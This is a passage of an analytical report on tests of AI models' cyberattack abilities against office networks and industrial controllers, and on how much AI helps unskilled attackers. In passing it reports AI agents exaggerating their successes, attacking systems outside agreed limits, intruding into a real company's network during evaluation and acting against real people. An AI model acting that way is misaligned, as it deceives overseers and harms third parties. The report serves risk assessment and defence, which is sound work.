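The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be well below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12. Even 78% would be higher than any model's success rate on The Last Ones, a much easier test.

The newer model was also faster and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Many headlines instead cited GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some also compared that time with the five months it took to build the test network, which is misleading because building and securing a network takes much longer than finding one way through it, for people as well as for AI. A fair comparison would need human attackers to try the same network.

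The models' methods may matter more than their speed, because a model that can work out a new route through a network threatens even an organisation that has closed all the well-known ones. AISI reported that both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its ranges before. The attackers in Anthropic's September report, by contrast, got in by methods that defenders already knew.

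The test differed from a real attack in several ways. AISI ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The network had automated security controls but no staff to notice and respond to an attack. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network is easier to navigate but offers fewer ways in, so its size could have helped or hindered the models.

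A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started as intruders already inside the network. The result is therefore strong evidence that these models can spread through a fairly secure network, but much weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

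Many intruders begin with a stolen password or a compromised machine, so the mistake does not make the test unrealistic. AISI considers its results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, and says the results support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in its highest category of cyber risk. In response to the results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. So far AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models, but it plans to test other companies' models.

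### Where models still fail

Models do worse in other tests, mainly because those tests are built differently. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of a model and a harness. The researchers, at Fudan University in China, wanted a public set of ranges that covers both breaking in from the internet and spreading through the network afterwards.

The first part used 15 real web applications with 110 flaws between them. Some of the flaws were already public, some were not, and the researchers had added others. At the hardest level, the agent received only the application's address. At easier levels, it also learned which pages had flaws, and then what kind of flaw each page had. The second part used eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The agent started with the address of an entry point, and at easier levels it also learned the network's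 layout and then its known flaws. Some of the networks had security software or honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to expose intruders.

GPT-5.5 running in Codex did best. Without hints, it solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. The web score roughly doubled, so much of the difficulty was in finding where to look. Unaided agents often missed pages that no visible link led to. But even with hints, GPT-5.5 failed two-thirds of the web tasks, so it often couldn't exploit a flaw when it knew roughly where the flaw was.

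These percentages aren't comparable with GPT-5.5's three full solutions of The Last Ones, because Liu and colleagues measured the share of many separate tasks the agent solved, while AISI counted how often a model completed one long chain of steps. The web score may also understate the agents' ability, since an intruder needs only one flaw that gives access, not all 110.

The agents' results varied from one run to the next, and they often failed partway through a chain of steps. On the defended networks, they walked into honeypots and left signs that would have warned a defender. Without being asked, they also found previously unknown flaws in popular software, including ComfyUI, an image-generation program, and altered their attacks to get past security software on some machines.

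Liu and colleagues concluded that the systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". That conclusion may be out of date, because the best model they tested was GPT-5.5, and Zero Energy has since shown how much the Astra models can do once inside a network. The finding that agents trip alarms may hold up better, because newer evidence supports it.

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on Irregular's individual network attack tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were nearly level at evading detection, at 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

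Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Yet the same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI describes as a well-secured network, on every attempt. These results do not necessarily conflict, because there is no common standard for how secure a "hardened" system is. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on Irregular's network tasks but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the network tested.

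Test results also depend on the harness, the software that helps a model carry out an attack. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes the consulting firm's test of 18 American and Chinese models against a live corporate network. Each model had a machine to attack from and issued one command at a time, with no other software to help it. Only Claude Mythos completed the break-in. As the headline suggests, adding a cheap piece of software erased the ranking, and Booz Allen itself warned against reading too much into it. Attackers rarely use a model without a harness. GTG-1002, for example, relied on its framework, so a test without one may greatly understate the danger of a weaker model.

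### What a range cannot show about a defended organisation

Models can attack systems outside a test range. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, models it was evaluating intruded into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tests cannot measure how often attacks would succeed against organisations that defend themselves.

The largest gap in these tests is that nobody responds to the attack. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra typically had about 15 hours to experiment, and nobody cut off a machine, changed a password or called in help. A real security team might do any of these within minutes of a clear warning, or might miss the warning altogether. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the NCSC observed in March 2026 that attacks by models at the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The Astra models came later, but Irregular's evasion scores give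 little reason to think that stealth has improved as quickly as other abilities. A model that had to avoid detection could also work more slowly and try fewer things, but we can't tell how much less capable that would make it from tests where noise has no consequences.

Ranges also leave out much of what an attacker must do to get into a network. AISI's models started inside the network, by design in The Last Ones and by mistake in Zero Energy, so they did not have to deceive an employee or break into a supplier first. AgentCyberRange includes attacks from the internet, but only through flaws in web applications.

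Scoring on a test range usually stops when the model reaches its goal in the network. An attacker still has to turn that access into a payment, useful intelligence or an outage. Thesis9 points out that Zero Energy does not test whether a model could keep its access or do real damage.

Some of the differences make real organisations easier to attack than a range. Most company networks are larger than AISI's and have more forgotten machines, shared passwords and old software. The specialists who built Zero Energy could secure every part of it before the test began, whereas a hospital's technicians have to keep running a network that has grown over decades and includes old scanners.

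How far the results apply therefore depends on the organisation. A bank with a round-the-clock security team has defences that none of AISI's published range tests included. A small hospital or rural utility may have automated security software but nobody monitoring it overnight. In that respect it is closer to Zero Energy, and its other defences may be no better than those of The Last Ones.

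## Can models attack the control systems of a power plant?

An agent that takes over a power company's office network still has to reach the operational technology (OT) and make the equipment do something harmful. Several groups tested AI models on this part of an attack in 2026. In the laboratory, the best model succeeded in more than half of its attempts, but the systems it attacked were much simpler than a working power plant and had no staff watching them.

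### Why OT was expected to be harder

Most office networks run the same few operating systems, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about them. Industrial equipment varies far more. Controllers from different manufacturers use different protocols (the rules by which machines exchange messages), and documentation can be scarce. Two plants with the same controller will usually have programmed it differently. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pump whose command is a named variable on one programmable logic controller (PLC) and a numbered memory location on another. An intruder who can send commands to the second PLC still has to work out which location holds the pump's command.

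This variety used to discourage attackers, because what they learned about one site was often useless at the next. In Alspach (2026), *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint says there could be just 12 of a given system in the world, but he thinks AI makes even a one-off target worth studying, since the work may now take "$3 and three minutes". Harry Thomas, a founder of the OT security firm Frenos, adds that attackers can get from AI what they might once have had to learn from an engineer who knew the system. Both companies sell protection against such attacks.

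The physical process is a further obstacle. A controller keeps correcting the equipment, so if an intruder opens a valve, the controller may close it a moment later. Other parts of its program may intervene when a reading gets too high. To cause lasting harm, the intruder has to know how the process will respond and how the controller will then react. Some intruders have started to collect this knowledge. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* describes findings by the industrial security company Dragos that attackers in 2025 were mapping the control loops of critical infrastructure, meaning they were working out which sensors and controllers govern which equipment.

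An attack on OT can succeed at three levels:

- **Reaching a controller:** the intruder can exchange data with it.
- **Disrupting it:** the intruder crashes the controller or pushes the process out of its normal range.
- **Causing a chosen physical effect:** the intruder makes the process do something decided in advance, such as holding a tank above a dangerous temperature.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber range Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. As in The Last Ones, nobody defends the network and the model starts with access to it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper AISI published in March 2026, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest models were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and the best run completed three.

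A model can score low on Cooling Tower without being bad at OT, because the IT steps come before the control system. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April, and AISI said it got stuck on the IT sections. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 failed for the same reason. These failures are therefore little evidence of what either model would have done with the control system.

By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's announcement did not describe the route the model took, and much of the improvement may have been ordinary IT skill that got it past the earlier obstacle. But completing the range also requires dealing with the control system, so the three successful runs show some OT ability. It is unclear how reliable that ability is, because three successes in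 ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI does not appear to have published a Cooling Tower result since then. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after an incident, reported in August, in which agents with internet access acted against real people. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most of this work could resume. The main result since then is on Zero Energy, an office network. OpenAI's two Astra models solved it in every completed run, so they would probably get through Cooling Tower's IT steps more often than Mythos Preview did, but this is a guess until AISI tests them.

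### Attacks on real controllers

PLCBench separates OT skill from IT skill better, because its agents start with network access to a PLC. Zhou and colleagues connected each of four real PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to a computer simulation of a physical process. The simulation sent sensor readings to the PLC, the PLC sent back commands as it would in a plant, and the simulation calculated how the process would respond. The agents could therefore attack real PLCs without damaging any tanks or heaters.

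The four processes were a single tank, a heated process, a tank in which level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four connected tanks. The researchers gave the agent the PLC's address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and a limited view of the readings. They did not tell it which protocol the PLC used, how the PLC's program worked or which memory locations controlled the equipment. Each run was limited to an hour or 100 actions, whichever came first. Five models attempted each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

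The researchers scored the runs from their own recordings of the network traffic and the simulated process, and ignored the agents' own claims of success. This was a sensible precaution, given how often Claude exaggerated its successes in the GTG-1002 campaign. The table groups the results by the three levels.

| Level | What the agent achieved | Runs, out of 240 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the controller | Read data from it | 142 | 59% |
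| Reaching the controller | Changed a value that the process depends on | 137 | 57% |
| Disrupting it | Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 | 48% |
| Causing a chosen effect | Held the harmful state set as the goal for 30 seconds | 75 | 31% |

The overall success rate is the product of the rates at the three levels:

chance of chosen effect = chance of reaching × chance of disrupting once there × chance of the chosen effect after disruption

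Together, the five models achieved the chosen effect in about 31% of runs (0.59 × 0.81 × 0.65), but their results varied widely. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15, Kimi K2.7 in nine, Claude Sonnet 5 in eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro in five.

GPT-5.5 was also the only model to succeed at least once with every combination of PLC and process, though it succeeded all three times with only nine of the 16. It changed a relevant value in 40 runs and achieved the chosen effect in 38 of them. Most of its failures thus came from being unable to communicate with the PLC rather than from difficulty with the physical process. The process was still a serious obstacle for the other four models, which changed a relevant value in 97 runs but achieved the chosen effect in only 37.

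The unfamiliar protocols protected some PLCs more than others. On the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, the agents read data in 118 of 120 runs. On the Beckhoff PLC, they always found the right service but obtained data in only 12 of 60 runs. On the Mitsubishi PLC, they found the service in only 12 of 60 runs. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ever managed to communicate with either of these last two PLCs.

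Zhou and colleagues then repeated the test with a software version of a PLC that used a single common protocol. This time all 60 runs changed a relevant value, and half achieved the chosen effect. The researchers concluded that an awkward protocol slows agents down but should not count as a lasting defence. An attacker with some expertise could presumably solve the communication problem once and give the solution to a weaker model.

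### How much does the physical process protect a plant?

In the heated process, the agent had to keep the temperature above 130°C for 30 seconds. The controller forced cooling if the temperature passed 135°C, so an agent that turned the heat up to the maximum could trigger the cooling and lose the temperature it was trying to hold. The agent therefore had to watch the readings and adjust. Of the 36 runs in which agents changed a relevant value, 20 reached the goal.

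The four connected tanks were harder. The agent had to fill one tank above 85% while keeping another between 45% and 60%, and a change meant for one tank could also affect others. Of the 33 runs in which the agent changed a relevant value, 11 succeeded, compared with 25 of 34 for the single tank. A large generating unit has many more connected variables than four tanks, so its complexity may offer more protection than any of these simulations did. But GPT-5.5's results are a reason not to rely on that protection for long, and OpenAI had a stronger model by the end of the year.

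In a further experiment with three of the processes and the two easier PLCs, agents did better when the researchers showed them extra readings and recent trends. The share of runs that reached the goal after a relevant change rose from 44% to 64%. The extra readings contained no information about the PLC's memory or program, so the agents probably improved because they understood the process better. An intruder who can see the operators' displays would have a similar advantage. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend that access to detailed monitoring data should not automatically include permission to change settings.

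A real plant may have protection that the simulations lacked. Each test involved a single controller, and no operators tried to bring the process back to normal. The protective logic ran in the controller's own program, whereas some dangerous processes have a separate safety system that an intruder who controls the controller may be unable to reach. The researchers also did not study whether the harmful states, such as thirty seconds of excessive heat in a simulated vessel, would have damaged equipment.

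Even the failed runs could matter in a real plant. In 40 runs, the agent kept the process in an abnormal state for at least five seconds but could not hold the final state for 30 seconds. An operator who saw such readings without knowing the cause might well shut the equipment down.

### Breaking into the controller itself

The PLCs in that study were set up to accept changes from anyone who could communicate with them, so the agents did not need to exploit a software flaw. If a controller restricts who can change its settings, an intruder may need an exploit that takes over the device. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported in September that Claude could help hackers develop attacks on PLCs that water utilities use. The study behind the story, by the security company Forescout, is much less alarming than the headline.

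Forescout already had a working exploit for a PLC made by the German company WAGO, and a Forescout researcher used Claude Code to adapt the exploit to a similar model. Claude had the original exploit, a copy of the second PLC's built-in software and a real device to test on, but not the source code or a tool for watching what happened inside the device while it ran.

Claude crashed the PLC, which counts as disruption as the term is used here. Making the PLC run code of the attacker's choice took far longer. Claude pursued wrong explanations, analysed irrelevant parts of the software and filled its context window several times. The researcher had to steer it away from dead ends, supply additional analysis and switch from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6, which could handle a longer history. This final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in model fees. Once Claude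 had worked out the main problem, it produced two harmless demonstration programs in 12 minutes.

Forescout then asked Claude to build a tool for controlling the PLC remotely. While testing an early version, Claude wrote to the wrong area of memory and permanently disabled the device.

Forescout concedes that one could argue the same researcher would have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the PLC. The study covers only one exploit and one target, so it can't establish how often the method would work. It also used models that were well behind the best available by December 2026. Its most useful finding may be that most of the time went on one problem specific to that device, and the attack code followed quickly. If newer models can solve such problems with less help, attackers could adapt one exploit to many related controllers.

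The destroyed PLC also shows why an agent's mistakes matter more in OT, where a single mistake may destroy the equipment the attacker is trying to control and force the utility to replace it. That would be a failure for a spy who wanted quiet access, but an attacker who wanted an outage might not mind.

### From attack plans to moving equipment

A much larger study, by Frenos, tested whether models can plan an attack on OT. Sabin (2026) reported the results in October in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on 10 models, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%.

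The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the strongest American one in 5.2%. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so some planning ability already seems to be beyond the control of AI developers. The best model in the weaker frontier group succeeded in 31.9% of attempts. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, and the gap between 31.9% and 36.2% could easily be chance.

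Frenos scored the plans but did not carry them out, so a success in its study does not reach even the first of the three levels. A sensible plan can fail because a password has changed or a controller does not act on the command. In PLCBench, almost half of the runs that read data from the controller still failed to cause the chosen effect. However, Thomas said that Frenos used a fairly simple harness and that a better one might have improved the scores. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the results difficult for others to check. It also sells OT security, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

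Booz Allen, the consulting firm that tested 18 models against a corporate network, also let models attack physical equipment in an isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised machine at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when blocked, and they moved physical equipment. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) gives the same time for breaking in and manipulating equipment combined, so the figure may cover more of the attack than Townsend suggests.

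This test is important because it connected the IT part of an attack to a physical result, which PLCBench did not attempt. But moving equipment is easier than holding a process in a dangerous state while a controller keeps correcting it, and the perfect scores in eight scenarios may partly reflect how easy the scenarios were. Booz Allen also sells OT security, and its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 assessments of industrial systems and several in-house OT laboratories.

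Models have therefore reached all three levels in laboratories. The evidence for the first two is strong, since agents read data from real PLCs in well over a hundred runs and disturbed the simulated process in most of those. The best evidence for the third, causing a chosen physical effect, is GPT-5.5's 38 successes in PLCBench, all against one controller and a simplified process.

How closely a site matches these test conditions depends largely on its network. At a plant whose control network is properly isolated, an agent would first have to break into the office network and then cross into the control network, all without staff noticing. A small utility that has connected a PLC directly to the internet has already given the agent the access that Zhou and colleagues provided. The agent would still lack the description of the process that they also supplied, but it might not need much of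 one at a waterworks with a few pumps and tanks.

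## Does AI let unskilled attackers do what once took experts?

In nearly all tests so far, specialists chose the target, wrote the instructions and judged the results. Whether people without their expertise could do similar damage depends on uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with AI than with the best non-AI tools.

The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers recruit people of similar skill, give a random half of them an AI model, set everyone the same task and compare the results:

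uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Everyone in the trial should have search engines, published guides and standard security programs, because real novices have them. Suppose 50% of novices with AI break into a test machine and 40% of those without it do, an uplift of 10 percentage points. If the group without AI also had no search engine and only 10% of them succeeded, the uplift would appear to be 40 points, but most of that would come from being able to look things up.

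### What studies of people have found

Few such trials exist for hacking. AISI commissioned the most direct one from RAND, a US research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

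Most of the differences between participants with and without AI were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, so AI may have helped them start an attack more than it helped them finish one. Half of the participants with AI also ran into refusals, which slowed them down.

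The trial was too small to settle whether novices benefit. If each half included about 40 novices and about 40% of them finished, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 21 points. A trial would need roughly 110 novices in each half to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise in the completion rate from 30% to 48%. RAND's summary also describes the control group only as lacking AI. If that group's use of ordinary search was limited too, the measured benefit of AI would be too high. Still, the results make it unlikely that the chatbots of 2025 turned many novices into competent attackers.

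A chatbot gives advice, but the person still has to do the work. In 2026 RAND gave the same challenges to a coding agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to deal with frozen programs. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve challenges that had defeated almost all the human participants.

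No novices took part in this second test, and the researchers already knew the challenges. One model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target. That is a flaw in the test, but the same thing could happen in a hospital if technicians don't fully clean up after an earlier break-in.

A later trial did give people an agent, though the participants already had some experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted them into 20 pairs with similar experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

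The people with AI found more genuine weaknesses, on more machines, and more people in that group found weaknesses in the internal network. But the best individual score came from someone without AI. The AI group also attacked far more systems outside the agreed limits. That could lose a professional tester a client, and a criminal using an agent inside a hospital might disrupt equipment they never meant to touch.

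Hacking competitions provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. The weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than similar teams without AI, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, while elite AI teams were about four times as fast as their rivals. But the AI teams' advantage in the share of challenges solved was smaller among the best teams. Their share was 3.2 times as high overall and 1.7 times as high among the top 5%. AI may therefore mainly make experts faster, while giving less skilled people a chance to solve problems they otherwise could not. However, the teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have been more capable or more committed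 to begin with.

None of these studies compared complete novices using a current agent with novices using ordinary tools. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) gave an agent system to just one undergraduate with no hacking experience. Without a proper trial, nobody can say how many more people can now attack a hospital. Even a good trial wouldn't show whether they would want to, because its participants have permission and don't risk prison.

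### Why a model's own score does not measure uplift

The success rates that AISI and others publish for models working alone don't measure uplift, because they include no comparison with what an attacker could do without the model. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested models from mid-2025 on eight tasks that a "script kiddie", hackers' name for someone who depends on programs written by others, might attempt. This tests what the models will produce, not what a novice would manage to do with it.

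A model's score when working alone can understate how much it helps a person. Yu and colleagues also let their agent attack the test network alone, and it did not get into any internal machines, though this was only one run and a second might have gone better. People using the same agent still did better than people without it, partly because they could redirect it.

Most people may also get less help from an agent than its score suggests. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis et al., 2026) studied a 24-hour university contest in which 41 of the 95 contestants used an AI assistant that recorded their conversations. The best autonomous agent would have come second, at a cost of $96.32. Contestants often got less from the assistant because they left out important details or kept repeating a question in the hope of a better answer. Some who knew little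 about hacking but a lot about using AI did well, while some with more hacking knowledge but little AI experience solved few challenges.

The user's skill matters less when an agent needs no guidance. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI reported that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. An attacker can make up for some lack of skill by paying for more tokens.

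Some of an attacker's work happens outside the network, though. A novice may pick a victim that cannot pay, or believe an agent that wrongly describes a worthless file as a secret. After the break-in, an extortionist has to judge what the data is worth, negotiate, and collect the payment without revealing their identity. If only one novice in ten can do all this, even an agent that breaks in perfectly can't make more than one in ten a successful extortionist. This is less reassuring for hospitals than for other victims, because an attack may harm patients even if the attacker is never paid.

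### A low-skilled attacker with 600 firewalls

The clearest real case is a campaign that Amazon's security researchers discovered in early 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. AWS rated the attacker's own technical skill as low to medium.

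The attacker got in without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls, because their owners had left the administrators' login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check such as a code from a phone. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write programs, draw up attack plans and organise the stolen data. Once, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more of it.

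At several organisations, the attacker took over the central directory of user accounts and copied all the credentials stored in it. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which ransomware gangs do so that victims cannot restore their files. AWS saw this as possible preparation for ransomware but did not report that any followed, so it is unclear whether the campaign made money.

The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest route. If a victim had installed its updates or closed an unneeded connection, the AI's plan stopped working, and the attacker could neither repair the broken exploit nor think of another approach. The attacker described one victim's key systems as "well-protected" in notes, and usually responded to such obstacles by moving on to an easier target. The attacker also left plans, stolen passwords and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server,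 which let AWS reconstruct the campaign in detail.

AWS judged that an operation of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. This is an expert opinion, not a measurement of how much AI helped. Guessing the passwords did not require AI, which probably made more difference after the first login, when the attacker had to understand hundreds of unfamiliar networks. The campaign ended in February 2026, and a stronger agent might have got past some of the obstacles that stopped this attacker. The victims seem to have had little in common except exposed firewalls, so a small hospital with a weak password would have been as good a target as any other.

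### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

That attacker relied on commercial services, whose owners can refuse requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model loses this control as soon as someone downloads a copy. So how soon novices can use the abilities of today's best closed models without safeguards depends largely on how far behind open-weight models are.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with a closed model that performs about as well and counts the months between their releases. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, put it at 6 to 7 months in October in *Open-weight models*. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open-weight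 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a closed model that Anthropic had released in June.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Models released January to September 2025 | Internal evaluations | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
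| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | About 4.5 months |

The estimates differ partly because the tests require different skills. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was further behind on The Last Ones, which requires a model to sustain a long attack, than on short tasks. The difference between tests can be much larger. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that AISI and its US counterpart ran on Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, well over half as many as the leading American models. The testers also asked for exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The leading models gained full control over what that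 software ran in 20 cases on average, but Kimi K3 never did.

The gap in ability between open-weight models and the leading models can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. For a while after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, a model six months behind was much further behind in ability than a model six months behind had been a year earlier. Open-weight models then make a similar jump in ability when they catch up.

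The gap is also longer if one uses November, when Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights for download, instead of October, when it released the model. For most attackers, though, the comparison with Mythos 5 is a little artificial, because Anthropic restricts access to that model. Kimi K3.1 Pro gave them capabilities they had never had.

### What Kimi K3.1 Pro did in AISI's new ranges

All three ranges have better security than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the easiest, Doing Life, as a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside without any passwords, and the only way in is a website that AISI deliberately made vulnerable. The third range is Zero Energy, which OpenAI's Astra models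 had solved.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, a "match" means only that AISI found no clear difference. The tie on Zero Energy is even weaker evidence of similar ability, because two models of quite different ability can both score zero. It does show, though, that both were well behind the Astra models.

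Kimi's one success on Doing Life Advanced may matter most to a small hospital. Starting from outside, the model completed an attack on a network whose machines had their security updates installed. But AISI had planted the route, and Martin (2026) notes in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that there were no human defenders. A success cost about $42 in model fees. AISI had switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 for the test, whereas Kimi, in its ordinary form, refused none of the tasks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

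### What it takes to run such a model

Running a large model privately takes a lot of memory. The size of the weights in bytes is roughly:

memory = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, while even an expensive graphics card for home computers has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who wants to run the model at a useful speed needs a server with several specialised chips, and has to set up the server, load the model and connect it to a harness. A system administrator could manage this, but most of the novices in RAND's trial probably could not without help.

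Most attackers don't need their own hardware to run a downloadable model. They can rent a server by the hour or pay a company that already hosts the model, as AISI did to test Kimi K3.1 Pro. A hosting company can look for misuse and close accounts, but a customer who loses one account can try another host. If a model has safeguards, removing them takes some knowledge of how to train models, but only one person has to do it because everyone else can download the modified copy.

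Smaller models may eventually make servers unnecessary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. If this pattern still holds and extends to hacking, someone with a good gaming computer could run a model as capable as Mythos 5 by about the middle of 2027. The pattern may not extend to hacking, because Epoch measured general ability, and long attacks involve far more text than most tests.

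### More attackers, or busier ones?

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) worry mainly about attackers who have technical skill but too little time. Such attackers used to choose between a tailored attack on a few valuable targets and a crude one on thousands. With agents, they can tailor an attack to each of the thousands, and they can still profit when most attempts fail, as long as each one is cheap. At $42 an attempt, a gang that gets paid once in a thousand attempts spends $42,000 on model fees for each payment. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but most of the real campaigns fit it. GTG-1002, for example, needed skilled people to build its framework before the agents could do much.

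The case for expecting many new attackers rests more on recent evidence, such as RAND's second test and the firewall campaign. US agencies have also warned that AI lowers the expertise needed to attack PLCs. On this view, the disappointing results of RAND's human trial were already out of date when RAND published them, because AI had advanced.

The two possibilities can produce the same number of attacks but very different amounts of harm. In the earlier example, a hundred experienced groups working ten times as fast would add 4,500 attempts a year, and so would nine hundred new groups. If experienced groups succeed in 20% of their attempts and newcomers in 2%, the experienced groups would add 900 break-ins a year and the newcomers 90. But of these figures, better agents are most likely to raise the newcomers' success rate, and at 10% the newcomers would add 450.

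At the end of 2026, the evidence that AI helps capable groups do more is still stronger than the evidence that it enables complete novices, because the former includes many real campaigns and the latter comes mostly from tests of agents. The first newcomers will probably be people like the firewall attacker, who can run a program and follow a plan but could not have written either, rather than complete novices. They may choose hospitals and small utilities simply because these are easy to break into. They may also do more lasting damage than they intend. An experienced ransomware gang has a reason to make sure it can unlock a victim's files, since future victims will stop paying if it can't. A newcomer with a badly tested program may be unable to restore a hospital's records even after the hospital has paid.

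## What do cyberattacks do to hospitals, and has AI been used in them?

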